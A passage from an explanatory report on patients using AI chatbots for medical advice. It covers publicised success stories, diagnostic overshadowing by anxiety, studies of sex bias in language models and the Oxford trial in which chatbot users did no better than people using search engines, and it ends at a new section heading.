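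Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* describes a viral Reddit post by a man whose wife developed a fever after having a cyst removed. Her doctor had said the cyst wasn't infected and she wanted to wait, but ChatGPT told them to go to the emergency room immediately. She had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the post is true, the advice was right for a fever after surgery.

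A chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would produce plenty of stories like these, but it would also send many people to A&E with minor problems such as insect bites. Judging this kind of help requires knowing how many people a chatbot sends to hospital needlessly and how many it wrongly tells to stay at home. The second error has led to lawsuits against OpenAI.

### Explaining a result

Pippa Collins-Gould's doctors had already found her cancer and removed it when she turned to ChatGPT. They just hadn't told her what it was.

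Collins-Gould, 29, works in childcare in Cambridge. Mayern reports in *ChatGPT helped this woman figure out she had cancer* that Collins-Gould saw her GP in April 2025 about a recurring chest infection, and the GP noticed that the left side of her neck looked abnormal. An ultrasound in June found a lump on her thyroid, which became painful and swelled to the size of a golf ball. She went to A&E, where she says staff told her it was "probably nothing". A biopsy was inconclusive, and in July surgeons at Addenbrooke's Hospital removed the lump.

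She was at work when she found the results in MyChart, an app that shows patients their medical records. She put the whole report into ChatGPT, which told her she had encapsulated angioinvasive follicular thyroid cancer. Her consultant later confirmed the diagnosis.

A diagnosis that specific can't be made from a sore neck. "Encapsulated" means that the tumour has a shell of tissue around it, and "angioinvasive" means that it has grown into blood vessels. A pathologist sees these features by examining slices of the lump under a microscope, so the diagnosis came from the laboratory. A follicular tumour is cancer if it has broken through its shell or into a vessel. The earlier biopsy couldn't show this because a needle draws out loose cells, so the lump had to be removed to find out.

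Mayern writes that the hospital released the results early by mistake, but the hospital's statement suggests that the app worked as intended and the appointment came too late. The hospital said the app holds back results that may confirm cancer for 21 days so that staff can break the news in person, and it regretted that nobody had done so in that time. Collins-Gould praised her treatment and its speed, but she said that ChatGPT had explained the cancer to her more than her consultant had.

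Her use of the chatbot was less risky than the others' because the report already contained the conclusion and ChatGPT only had to translate it. Weinstock had given it two blood results with no conclusion, so it supplied its own list, which included cancer. Burt Rosen, a 60-year-old in Oregon with two kinds of cancer, also uses AI to translate his test results. He sometimes asks for the answer in the voice of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, which he finds easier to remember. He told Michigan Public that his oncologist no longer has to spend appointments explaining scans to him, so they use the time to plan what to do next.

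### How success stories reach the public

Patients were diagnosing themselves from search engines and forums long before ChatGPT, and The Star notes that it is easy to find some who were proven right and others who were catastrophically wrong. The chatbot successes that the public hears about have been selected at several stages.

Which accounts get published depends partly on what sells. Tyla labels both Tesoriere's story and Garnreiter's "Real Life", a staple of British magazines in which members of the public describe an ordeal. News agencies such as SWNS, which was behind much of the Tesoriere coverage, buy these stories and sell them on with pictures. An agency can sell the story of a woman whose rare disease ChatGPT spotted to a dozen outlets, but would struggle to sell one about a woman whose blood test came back normal after ChatGPT suggested lupus. Success stories can also spread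 far from where they began. Mayern's article about a Cambridge patient appeared on the website of a television station in Yakima, in the American state of Washington.

AI companies publish success stories too. OpenAI put Bannon's on its Academy website in February 2026, ten months after TRT Balkan ran it. OpenAI's article ends with her saying that ChatGPT "really saved my life" and mentions no patient whom the chatbot misled. The medical details may all be accurate, but OpenAI chose her story because it ended well.

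Other stories come directly from patients, as Crystal's video did. Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients using AI, told Michigan Public that a number of them had described themselves to him as "zebras", meaning patients with rare illnesses. The term comes from a medical saying that a doctor who hears hoofbeats should think of horses (common illnesses) before zebras. Patients who turned out to have common illnesses have little reason to write to him.

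Disasters make the news as well, but duller outcomes, such as an unnecessary scan, a month of worry or a GP appointment spent ruling something out, usually don't. UNN's *ChatGPT turns people into hypochondriacs*, which retells an article in The Atlantic, describes one such case. After a routine examination, a 46-year-old man from Liverpool was told that he had blood cancer, and he spent hours a day for almost two weeks discussing it with ChatGPT. Further tests ruled the cancer out, but he kept talking to the chatbot for months, looking for new symptoms and suspecting other diseases. Garnreiter took ChatGPT's talk of blood cancer too lightly and he took it too seriously, but at the time neither had a good way to judge how seriously to take it.

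Nobody counts the people whom chatbots misdirect, but the AXA Health survey comes closest. Workplace Insight's *People are using AI tools to self-diagnose* reports that 59% of people who check symptoms with a chatbot had delayed speaking to a professional because it reassured them. The same share said it had worried them into seeking help that turned out to be unnecessary, so at least 18% had experienced both. These answers don't measure harm, since someone who puts off seeing a GP about a cold has lost nothing, but they do suggest that chatbots commonly misdirect people, while a diagnosis like Tesoriere's is very rare.

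In a Canadian survey, patients who acted on health advice from AI were five times as likely to be harmed as those who didn't, according to Clive Flashman of Patient Safety Learning, cited in BMJ Future Health (2026). But people who rely on a chatbot may already be sicker or less able to see a doctor, so the advice may not have caused all of the difference. In the same survey, 97% of doctors said they had stepped in to prevent harm after a patient followed misleading online or AI advice. That figure could include doctors who had done so only once, and cases where the advice came from an ordinary website.

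The people in the success stories also differ from most users. In a poll published by King's Health Partners (2026), the most common reasons for asking a chatbot about health were convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%). Gamwell and Costello had already been through years of failed appointments. Doctors had ruled out many of the common explanations by then, so a rare or neglected one was more likely than it would be for someone asking out of curiosity.

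The New York Times found that many of the successes its readers shared came from people with medical expertise, though it gave no figure. Gamwell's training as a physical therapist helped her describe the pain and reject bad suggestions. It probably also helped her get the procedure, since someone in that job knows whom to ask and how to make the case. Bannon, who works in marketing, had no such advantage. She got her antibody test by arguing with her doctor until the doctor gave in, which a patient with a wrong suggestion could also do.

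## Why physical illness is recorded as anxiety

Doctors told Tesoriere and Gamwell that they had anxiety, and Garnreiter, who had lymphoma, concluded the same about herself. The mistake is easy to make because anxiety causes physical symptoms. Adrenaline speeds up the heart and unsettles the gut. Fast breathing lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which causes dizziness and tingling fingers, and months of bad sleep cause exhaustion. An overactive thyroid, anaemia, an irregular heartbeat and early multiple sclerosis can each cause several of the same symptoms.

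No blood test or scan can detect anxiety, so doctors diagnose it mainly from what patients say. A woman who has felt ill for months without an explanation may well say, truthfully, that she is worried and sleeping badly. Her physical illness has then produced some of the evidence for anxiety.

### A reasonable first guess and a bad fourth one

Anxiety is also common. The figures in this example are all illustrative. Of 100,000 young women, 4 have HSP and 8,000 have anxiety. Of the women with HSP, 80% are unsteady and tired, compared with 5% of those with anxiety. Among these unsteady and tired women, 90% of those with HSP have stiff legs with overactive reflexes, compared with 0.1% of those with anxiety.

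| | HSP | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the condition | 4 | 8,000 |
| Those who are unsteady and tired | about 3 | 400 |
| Those who also have stiff legs and overactive reflexes | about 2.9 | 0.4 |

If anxiety and HSP were the only two possibilities, a GP who guessed anxiety after hearing about unsteadiness and fatigue would be right more than 99% of the time. Sending every such patient to a neurologist would mean 400 unnecessary referrals to find three women with HSP. But if the GP also finds stiff legs and overactive reflexes, HSP is about seven times as likely as anxiety.

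Waiting helps much less than examining the patient. If treatment cured half of the 400 women with anxiety and none of the three with a physical illness, anxiety would still be by far the more likely diagnosis among those who remained ill, by 200 to three. Several doctors could therefore repeat the diagnosis, each reasoning correctly from the symptoms alone, until one tested the patient's reflexes. By a fourth visit, however, doctors usually have more evidence, such as a failed treatment, a new symptom or an odd finding from an earlier examination. A doctor who still diagnoses anxiety without considering any of this is reasoning poorly, and GPs in England are now supposed to reconsider after three visits.

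The example makes HSP look more likely than it is because it leaves out other diseases. Multiple sclerosis also causes stiff legs and overactive reflexes, and it is much more common. The reflexes show only that something is probably wrong in the brain or spinal cord. The example also treats anxiety and HSP as alternatives, but a woman can have both, so a correct diagnosis of anxiety doesn't rule out HSP.

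Someone who gives a chatbot years of findings at once is asking it about the last row of the table, whereas the first doctor had to work from the row above. It would therefore be fairer to compare the chatbot's answer with that of a doctor who had the same complete list than with the first doctor's. If a chatbot had suggested HSP as the most likely explanation to all 403 unsteady and tired women, it would have been wrong about 400 of them.

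### Short appointments and scattered notes

A careful examination of the nervous system can take most of a ten-minute GP appointment. In *General practitioners’ experiences of providing somatic care*, an interview study about patients with severe mental illness, GPs said that lack of time made it harder to tell whether a symptom came from a physical disease, a medication or the mental illness. Sorting this out took extra work during and after the consultation. Some GPs had also spent time convincing hospital doctors and nurses that a referral was for a physical problem.

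British GPs keep a patient's long-term record, but hospitals keep their own notes and send the GP letters. A word like "anxiety" passes easily from letter to letter, while the reasons for it, or a nurse's remark about a strange reflex, may stay in the original notes. Staff may also miss details that do reach the record. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) points out that care records often span decades, so staff can't realistically read everything, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers didn't know what was in them.

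A doctor who does see the word "anxiety" can easily give it too much weight. Suppose all 403 women in the example leave their first appointment with "anxiety" in their notes. The entry doesn't help find the three with HSP, because it is in every woman's notes. A second doctor who treats it as new evidence is counting the same unsteadiness and fatigue twice.

### Diagnostic overshadowing

Diagnostic overshadowing occurs when doctors wrongly attribute a patient's physical symptoms to a mental health condition that she has, or that they think she has. *Diagnostic overshadowing* (Hallyburton, 2022), a review of 25 publications on the subject, defines the term more broadly, as attributing the symptoms of one illness to another that the patient is already known to have. The review concludes that overshadowing probably contributes to the higher death rate among people with mental illness.

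By either definition, a first mistaken diagnosis of anxiety in someone with no psychiatric history is an ordinary misdiagnosis. Overshadowing begins when later doctors use that diagnosis to explain new symptoms. The letter Tesoriere describes, which instructed staff to treat her as a mental health patient if she returned, would have made overshadowing more likely.

*Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process of Patients* (Shefer, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 18 doctors and 21 nurses from emergency departments and psychiatric teams at four British hospitals. The staff described cases in which a patient's mental illness, or something connected with it, had led to a wrong diagnosis or late treatment. They have little reason to invent failures in their own departments, which makes their accounts more credible, but interviews can't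 show how often such cases occur.

Patients with mental health conditions also had their pain assessed less often than other patients, according to *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions*, a 2026 review. Pain often became a secondary concern once staff had applied a psychiatric label. In *Although I'm mentally ill*, another 2026 study, patients said a psychiatric diagnosis had damaged their credibility with public authorities as well as in medical settings. One had diagnoses of borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse. Anxiety is more common and carries less stigma, so people with that label may face less suspicion.

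### Do doctors misdiagnose women more often?

Press articles often say that doctors misdiagnose women far more often than men, and British MPs have supported part of this complaint. In December 2024 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee reported that women with conditions such as endometriosis and heavy menstrual bleeding often found their symptoms "dismissed and normalised". It blamed stigma, poor education, a lack of research and "medical misogyny", and noted that gynaecology waiting lists had grown faster than any other specialty's. According to Pulse's *GPs need women's health training to end 'medical misogyny', say MPs*, the committee recognised that GPs were under pressure but still thought GPs dismissed women "far too readily".

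The committee reached similar conclusions about girls and young women in March 2026 (University of Oxford, 2026). Two months later, the UK government accepted the overarching findings in its *Government response to the Women and Equalities Committee report*. Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, takes an average of 9 years and 4 months to diagnose, according to the charity Endometriosis UK (2026).

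That is a very long time, but it can't show whether women fare worse than men, because almost everyone with endometriosis is a woman. Unlike Tesoriere, who got the wrong diagnosis, these patients mostly say that doctors treated their pain as a normal part of having periods, so they got no diagnosis.

Rare diseases that affect both sexes allow a direct comparison of how long women and men wait for a diagnosis. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries. Women waited an average of 5.4 years from first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis, and men waited 3.7. A minority with very long waits raised both averages. The median wait was a year for women and about seven months for men.

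Part of this gap could be because women have different diseases or fall ill at different ages. After Faye and colleagues adjusted for these differences, women still had 22% higher odds of a longer delay. The effect was larger after the first medical appointment than before it, so women weren't just slower to seek help. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases*, based on a Spanish patient registry, reports a similar figure of 25%.

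Age made a much bigger difference than sex. People whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited 10.4 years on average, and their odds of a longer delay were nearly five times those of people who fell ill at 50 or later. Tesoriere's limp began in childhood, so her age may have delayed her diagnosis more than her sex did.

Faye and colleagues also found that 73% of patients had had at least one misdiagnosis. That figure covers patients whose doctors named another physical disease, didn't take the symptoms seriously or thought they were psychological, so it doesn't show how many were told they had anxiety. Many participants joined the survey through patient organisations and Facebook, so it probably overrepresents people with bad experiences.

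For some common diseases the gap looks larger. *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors* cites a national study of heart attacks in which women were nearly twice as likely as men to get a wrong initial diagnosis. It also cites a review in which being a woman was often linked to more diagnostic errors in emergency departments, across several conditions. *Social disparities in patient safety in primary care*, a 2018 review, describes studies in which women were less likely to get a proper and timely diagnosis of bladder cancer or coronary heart disease. Bladder cancer often causes blood in the urine, but so do urinary infections, which are far more common in women. The same reasoning about base rates can therefore lead doctors to miss this cancer, even when no one mentions anxiety.

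The largest study, *Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women* (Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues, 2019), used hospital records for 6.9 million people in Denmark. In most areas of disease, though not cancer, women were older than men when a hospital first diagnosed them. Doctors may take longer to recognise illness in women, or women may fall ill later. The records don't show when symptoms began, and they leave out GP visits. Westergaard and colleagues suggest that oestrogen may protect women from some diseases for a time. Women also live longer, which gives them more years to develop the diseases of old age.

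Some evidence points the other way. In *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*, women made up a significantly smaller share of patients with diagnostic errors than of patients without them. Westergaard and colleagues note that doctors underdiagnose osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones, in men.

The press claim is therefore fair for heart attacks, exaggerated for rare diseases and unproven for illness in general. None of these studies compares how often doctors mistake physical illness for anxiety in women and in men. Some evidence comes from patients' accounts. *Evidence of inequities experienced by the rare disease community*, a 2025 review, describes four studies in which women felt that doctors had dismissed their symptoms or their children's before the diagnosis. In one, doctors attributed concern about a child's symptoms to mental ill health.

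### Sex bias in language models

Chatbots learn from text written by people, including doctors, so they could have picked up the same habits. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of 16 studies had detected gender bias. Many of those studies used models that are now old, and some tested tasks unrelated to diagnosis, such as writing recommendation letters.

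The Times reported in March 2026 that a London School of Economics study had found that AI models "systematically downplayed women's symptoms". This appears to be Rickman's study, whose result is much narrower. Rickman used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people, with an average age of 82, who were receiving care from a London council. A language model produced a male and a female version of each description, with the same facts. Four models then summarised them: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

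Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women, but Gemma's did. Its summaries for men contained about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health than those for women. They used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman found very few invented diagnoses, so the gap came mostly from problems left out of the women's summaries.

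A council that used such summaries to allocate care could give women less than they need. But Rickman didn't test ChatGPT or ask any model for a diagnosis, and only one of the two newer models showed the bias.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary from September 2026, goes further than The Times by saying that Gemma softened the facts about women into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety", which it calls diagnostic overshadowing. Rickman's published tables don't show that. Gemma used more mental health words for men. BART's summaries used "emotional" more often for women, but they used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

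For their study of heart disease, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) made a male and a female version of the notes of each of 50 American patients. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times for each version. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower for women in eight cases and higher in three. In four of these 11 cases, anxiety or panic disorder ranked higher when the patient was a woman.

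The effect was small. In a case of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, anxiety ranked about sixth for women and eighth for men, but the correct diagnosis usually ranked first for both. Some of the differences may reflect how common the illnesses actually are in each sex. The largest difference was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. It is several times more common in men, and the NHS routinely screens men for it at 65 but not women.

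Using base rates can still lead to bad advice about urgency. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three newer models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex. The table shows how often each model recommended an emergency department for 25-year-olds.

| Model | Women | Men |
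|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% |

For young women, the models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they more often suggested a tumour or other mass. The women's diagnosis was a sensible guess, but the condition can permanently damage eyesight, so suspecting it isn't a good reason to wait. At 65, when the condition is rare in both sexes, the gap disappeared. Wong tested only one set of symptoms and didn't let the models ask questions. Many of the answers that sent women to an ordinary doctor also described the appointment as urgent.

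A much larger test, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), gave more mixed results. Five models judged the urgency of more than 9,000 emergency cases based on real American visits, in male and female versions. When the two versions got different ratings, DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the woman about twice as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash leaned the same way, but less strongly. Two models were close to even, and one slightly favoured women. Removing the patient's name, age and sex almost eliminated the differences in Gemini's ratings. A patient could also leave out these details, but her age and sex often matter to a diagnosis.

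When models answer differently for men and women, the difference doesn't always put women at a disadvantage. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked four models for five possible diagnoses in each of 50 invented cases where the patient's sex should have made no difference. The lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58–78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this was probably chance, since the lists diverged more at higher randomness settings, and the study doesn't show that the women's lists were worse. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, a model's odds of diagnosing depression were half as high for women as for men, the opposite of what the stereotype would predict.

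The way a patient writes can matter more than her sex. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded patients' descriptions to sound more emotional, or more hesitant and anxious, and compared five models with ten doctors. With the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors in 92% of decisions, slightly more often than individual doctors did. More emotional wording lowered its agreement by ten percentage points. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and rewording often made this worse. An anxious message may therefore get a woman sent for a test she doesn't need, which is the opposite of the dismissal Tesoriere describes.

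These experiments varied the patient's sex, age or tone, but not whether she already had an anxiety diagnosis, so they don't show whether chatbots are prone to diagnostic overshadowing. The list that Tesoriere reportedly typed into ChatGPT didn't mention anxiety, but a chatbot that reads a user's medical records, as ChatGPT Health can, could find an anxiety diagnosis there.

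## The Oxford trial of 1,298 people using chatbots

In the experiments on sex bias, researchers wrote out each case for the model, but a patient at home has to decide for herself what to type and which parts of the answer to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary people do this. The chatbots could identify nearly all the illnesses on their own, but people using them identified the illnesses less often than people who mostly used a search engine.

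### How the trial worked

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each received £2.25 and read one or two descriptions of invented patients. They had to imagine being the patient and decide what to do.

The trial used ten vignettes. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Others involve gallstones, pneumonia, anaemia and the common cold. The vignettes include irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

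Three doctors wrote the vignettes and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each patient's symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' combined list.

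The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses.

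### Did the chatbots help?

The researchers also gave the full vignettes directly to the three models. The table compares the models' average scores with the participants'.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group | Chatbot users against controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 40–48% | Controls significantly better |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% | No significant difference |

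The paper's abstract says that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" on either measure, and University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) and The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) both repeat this. The wording understates the control group's advantage in naming a condition. The control group did better than the users of each of the three models, and if there were no real difference, gaps that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

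The article shows the control group's score on a graph but doesn't give the number. It does report that the controls' odds of naming a relevant condition (right answers for every wrong one) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users were right at most 34.5% of the time, the controls were right at most about 48% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the controls' score at more than 40%.

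The groups showed no detectable difference in how often they chose the right level of care, though a true difference of a few percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to judge the case less urgent than it was.

The models themselves were much worse at choosing the right level of care than at naming conditions. Even when given every detail, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7% of its attempts and Llama 3 in 48.8%, so better conversations with users wouldn't be enough to fix the advice on urgency. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, said in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted that this weakness is probably because models learn mostly from textbooks and case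 reports, which contain little of the practical judgement that doctors gain from experience.

The scoring may account for part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%. One match was enough and wrong answers carried no penalty, so a model that listed several conditions had a better chance of being right than participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, since the same rule applied to both.

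The vignettes may have suited the control group. The researchers drafted them from British guidance for GPs and chose common conditions with symptoms that are easy to describe. The NHS website covers such conditions well, in plain language, and usually includes advice on when to get help.

Participants didn't necessarily notice that the chatbot hadn't helped. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than controls to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

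### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers searched the conversations for conditions the chatbots had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average is about 69%, some 26 percentage points lower than when the chatbots were given the full vignette. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

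More correct diagnoses were lost after the chatbot had suggested them than before, although press coverage mostly blamed people for leaving out symptoms. Blackburn (2025) did report this in *Bot-ched advice*, an article about an early version of the paper in the British Medical Association's magazine. The right diagnosis had often appeared at some point in the chat, but by the end the participant no longer considered it a real possibility.

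Participants had trouble picking out the right conditions from the chatbots' wrong suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers were little better than a random choice from these suggestions would have been, with 38.7% of the conditions they named on the list.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette, to see what had gone wrong earlier on. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. One participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The vignette described gallstones, but the participant hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came.

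The New York Times concluded from these 16 conversations that about half the mistakes were user error. That is unfair to the users, because it is normal to start a conversation with an incomplete message, and in seven of the 16 cases the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Thirty conversations are also too few for a reliable percentage.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations they started with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others they focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot gave an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, which would be of little use in Britain.

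Several participants asked questions that invited a narrow answer, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Women who have already been told that their problem is anxiety might well begin with that question. Others judged the chatbot by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some participants coped well. One participant with the kidney stone vignette corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion.

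### One headache, two answers

The best-known conversation comes from the vignette about the student at the cinema. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain. It can kill within hours, so he needs emergency care.

One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt the eyes. These details were accurate, but the participant didn't mention that the headache had begun suddenly. This is the most important fact in the vignette, because a severe headache that peaks almost at once is the classic warning sign of a bleed.

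GPT-4o's reply suggested a migraine or a tension headache and included no question about how the headache started. It recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and ordinary painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, advice that could have been fatal to a patient who followed it.

Another participant with the same vignette wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", repeated that it had come on suddenly, mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o listed meningitis and a brain haemorrhage as possibilities and recommended going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance.

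"Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean told The New York Times. Bean and colleagues present the two conversations as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But "suddenly" is medically important, and a doctor would also have become more worried on hearing it. The first answer was still poor, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis even if it comes on slowly. GPT-4o already had enough information to ask more questions or send the person to hospital.

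It is also unclear how much the wording mattered. Language models can give different answers to the same message, and the second participant asked directly what to do. Testing the effect of one word would require sending each message many times with the word and many times without it.

### Invented patients and older models

Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, pointed out in The New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about a made-up illness than about their own. A participant who forgets a detail from the vignette faces no risk to her health. She also cannot answer a question that the vignette doesn't cover, whereas a real patient can press on her stomach and report where it hurts. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this left out the fear and urgency of a real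 emergency.

OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model in the trial and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. According to its figures, they were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. GPT-4o did not ask about the headache, which suggests that more follow-up questions would help. But a chatbot can ask more questions without asking the right one or making its answer easier to use.

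Better models don't necessarily lead people to better decisions. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the models already had the medical knowledge and that "the problem was interaction with people". The models sometimes scored above 80% on relevant questions from American medical licensing exams where participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. In Blackburn's article, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, compared this to passing a driving theory test, which doesn't make someone safe on the road.

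Developers often use a second model to play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Their results also didn't predict which vignettes people would find difficult. A company could therefore improve its chatbot's scores on exams and with simulated patients without learning whether the chatbot helps people.

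ChatGPT was slow at first to get better at judging how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes and detected no overall improvement in the newer ones. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither the Oxford figures nor this comparison shows how people would do with the chatbots of late 2026.

### Later trials with lay people

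Google ran a much larger experiment with people who had real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The basic version was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed to stick to health, and the user led the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two used the questions medical students learn, about when a symptom began, where it is, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two let the model choose its own questions.

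All four did significantly better than the basic version, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. The versions with the medical students' questions included the right diagnosis among their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, but the difference wasn't significant. The first question on the students' list is about how a symptom began, a detail missing from the first headache message.

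The lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. Those doctors couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot would be more accurate than a GP at an appointment.

These results do not clearly contradict the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. The closest Oxford figure is the 69% of conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and most of the drop in accuracy came after that point. Google's experiment had no group using a search engine, and it relied on users to report their doctors' diagnoses, which only about 9% did.

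People seem to like being questioned. In an earlier Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants asked about their own health and preferred a chatbot that sought more context. That chatbot asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary version. Preference doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the GPT-4o users in Oxford showed, but the finding means that a longer interview needn't drive users away.

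The closest repeat of the Oxford trial took place in China. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. According to its registration on Veeva, participants first guessed without help and then used either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, which makes it possible to see whether the help improved or worsened each person's answer. The registration gives no results.

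A trial in Pakistan by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, compares an ordinary chatbot with a more structured one designed to deal with both incomplete descriptions and misread advice. The trial was still recruiting in July 2026.

Commentators disagree about whether users or chatbots should change. Flashman, in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public to use these tools. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, written for American family doctors, wants chatbots to get better at asking questions. Bean also thinks the burden shouldn't fall on users. The Google results support changing the chatbot, since people using Google's gave better information without any training. Teaching may still help users choose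 among a chatbot's suggestions, a problem that better questions don't address.

### A patient with years of symptoms

Trial participants were paid £2.25 to work through two invented cases, whereas Tesoriere and Gamwell had lived with their symptoms for years and knew which ones kept coming back. Tesoriere could probably also draw on what earlier examinations had found, and Gamwell on her training as a physical therapist. They were therefore less likely to leave out an important detail than participants writing a few lines about someone else's headache.

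Someone in pain may be too tired to write a careful description, or too embarrassed to mention incontinence. After years without an answer, her strong motive to find one may also lead her to accept the first disease that seems to fit, or to keep asking until the chatbot agrees with her own theory. The trial can't show whether these problems outweigh the advantages of knowing the illness well.

Real patients can also go back and forth between a chatbot and their doctors. *More than Decision Support* (2026) had patients keep diaries of their chatbot conversations and medical appointments, with questions about how the advice differed. The Oxford participants had to settle on an answer alone, whereas Tesoriere only had to find one suggestion worth raising with her GP, who could reject it or look for a way to test it. For a patient who takes the chatbot's whole list to a doctor, the 69% is a better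 guide than the 34.5%, although the doctor must also deal with the wrong suggestions.

All these figures are for common conditions, and Bean and colleagues warn that results might differ for rare ones. The control group's advantage could shrink or disappear with a disease like HSP. The NHS has a page about HSP, but a person who searches for weak legs and bladder trouble will probably reach pages about more common causes first. A chatbot can consider all the symptoms together, which should make it easier to find a rare disease that matches, but also easier to find a false match.

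## Tests on full case records and on clinic patients

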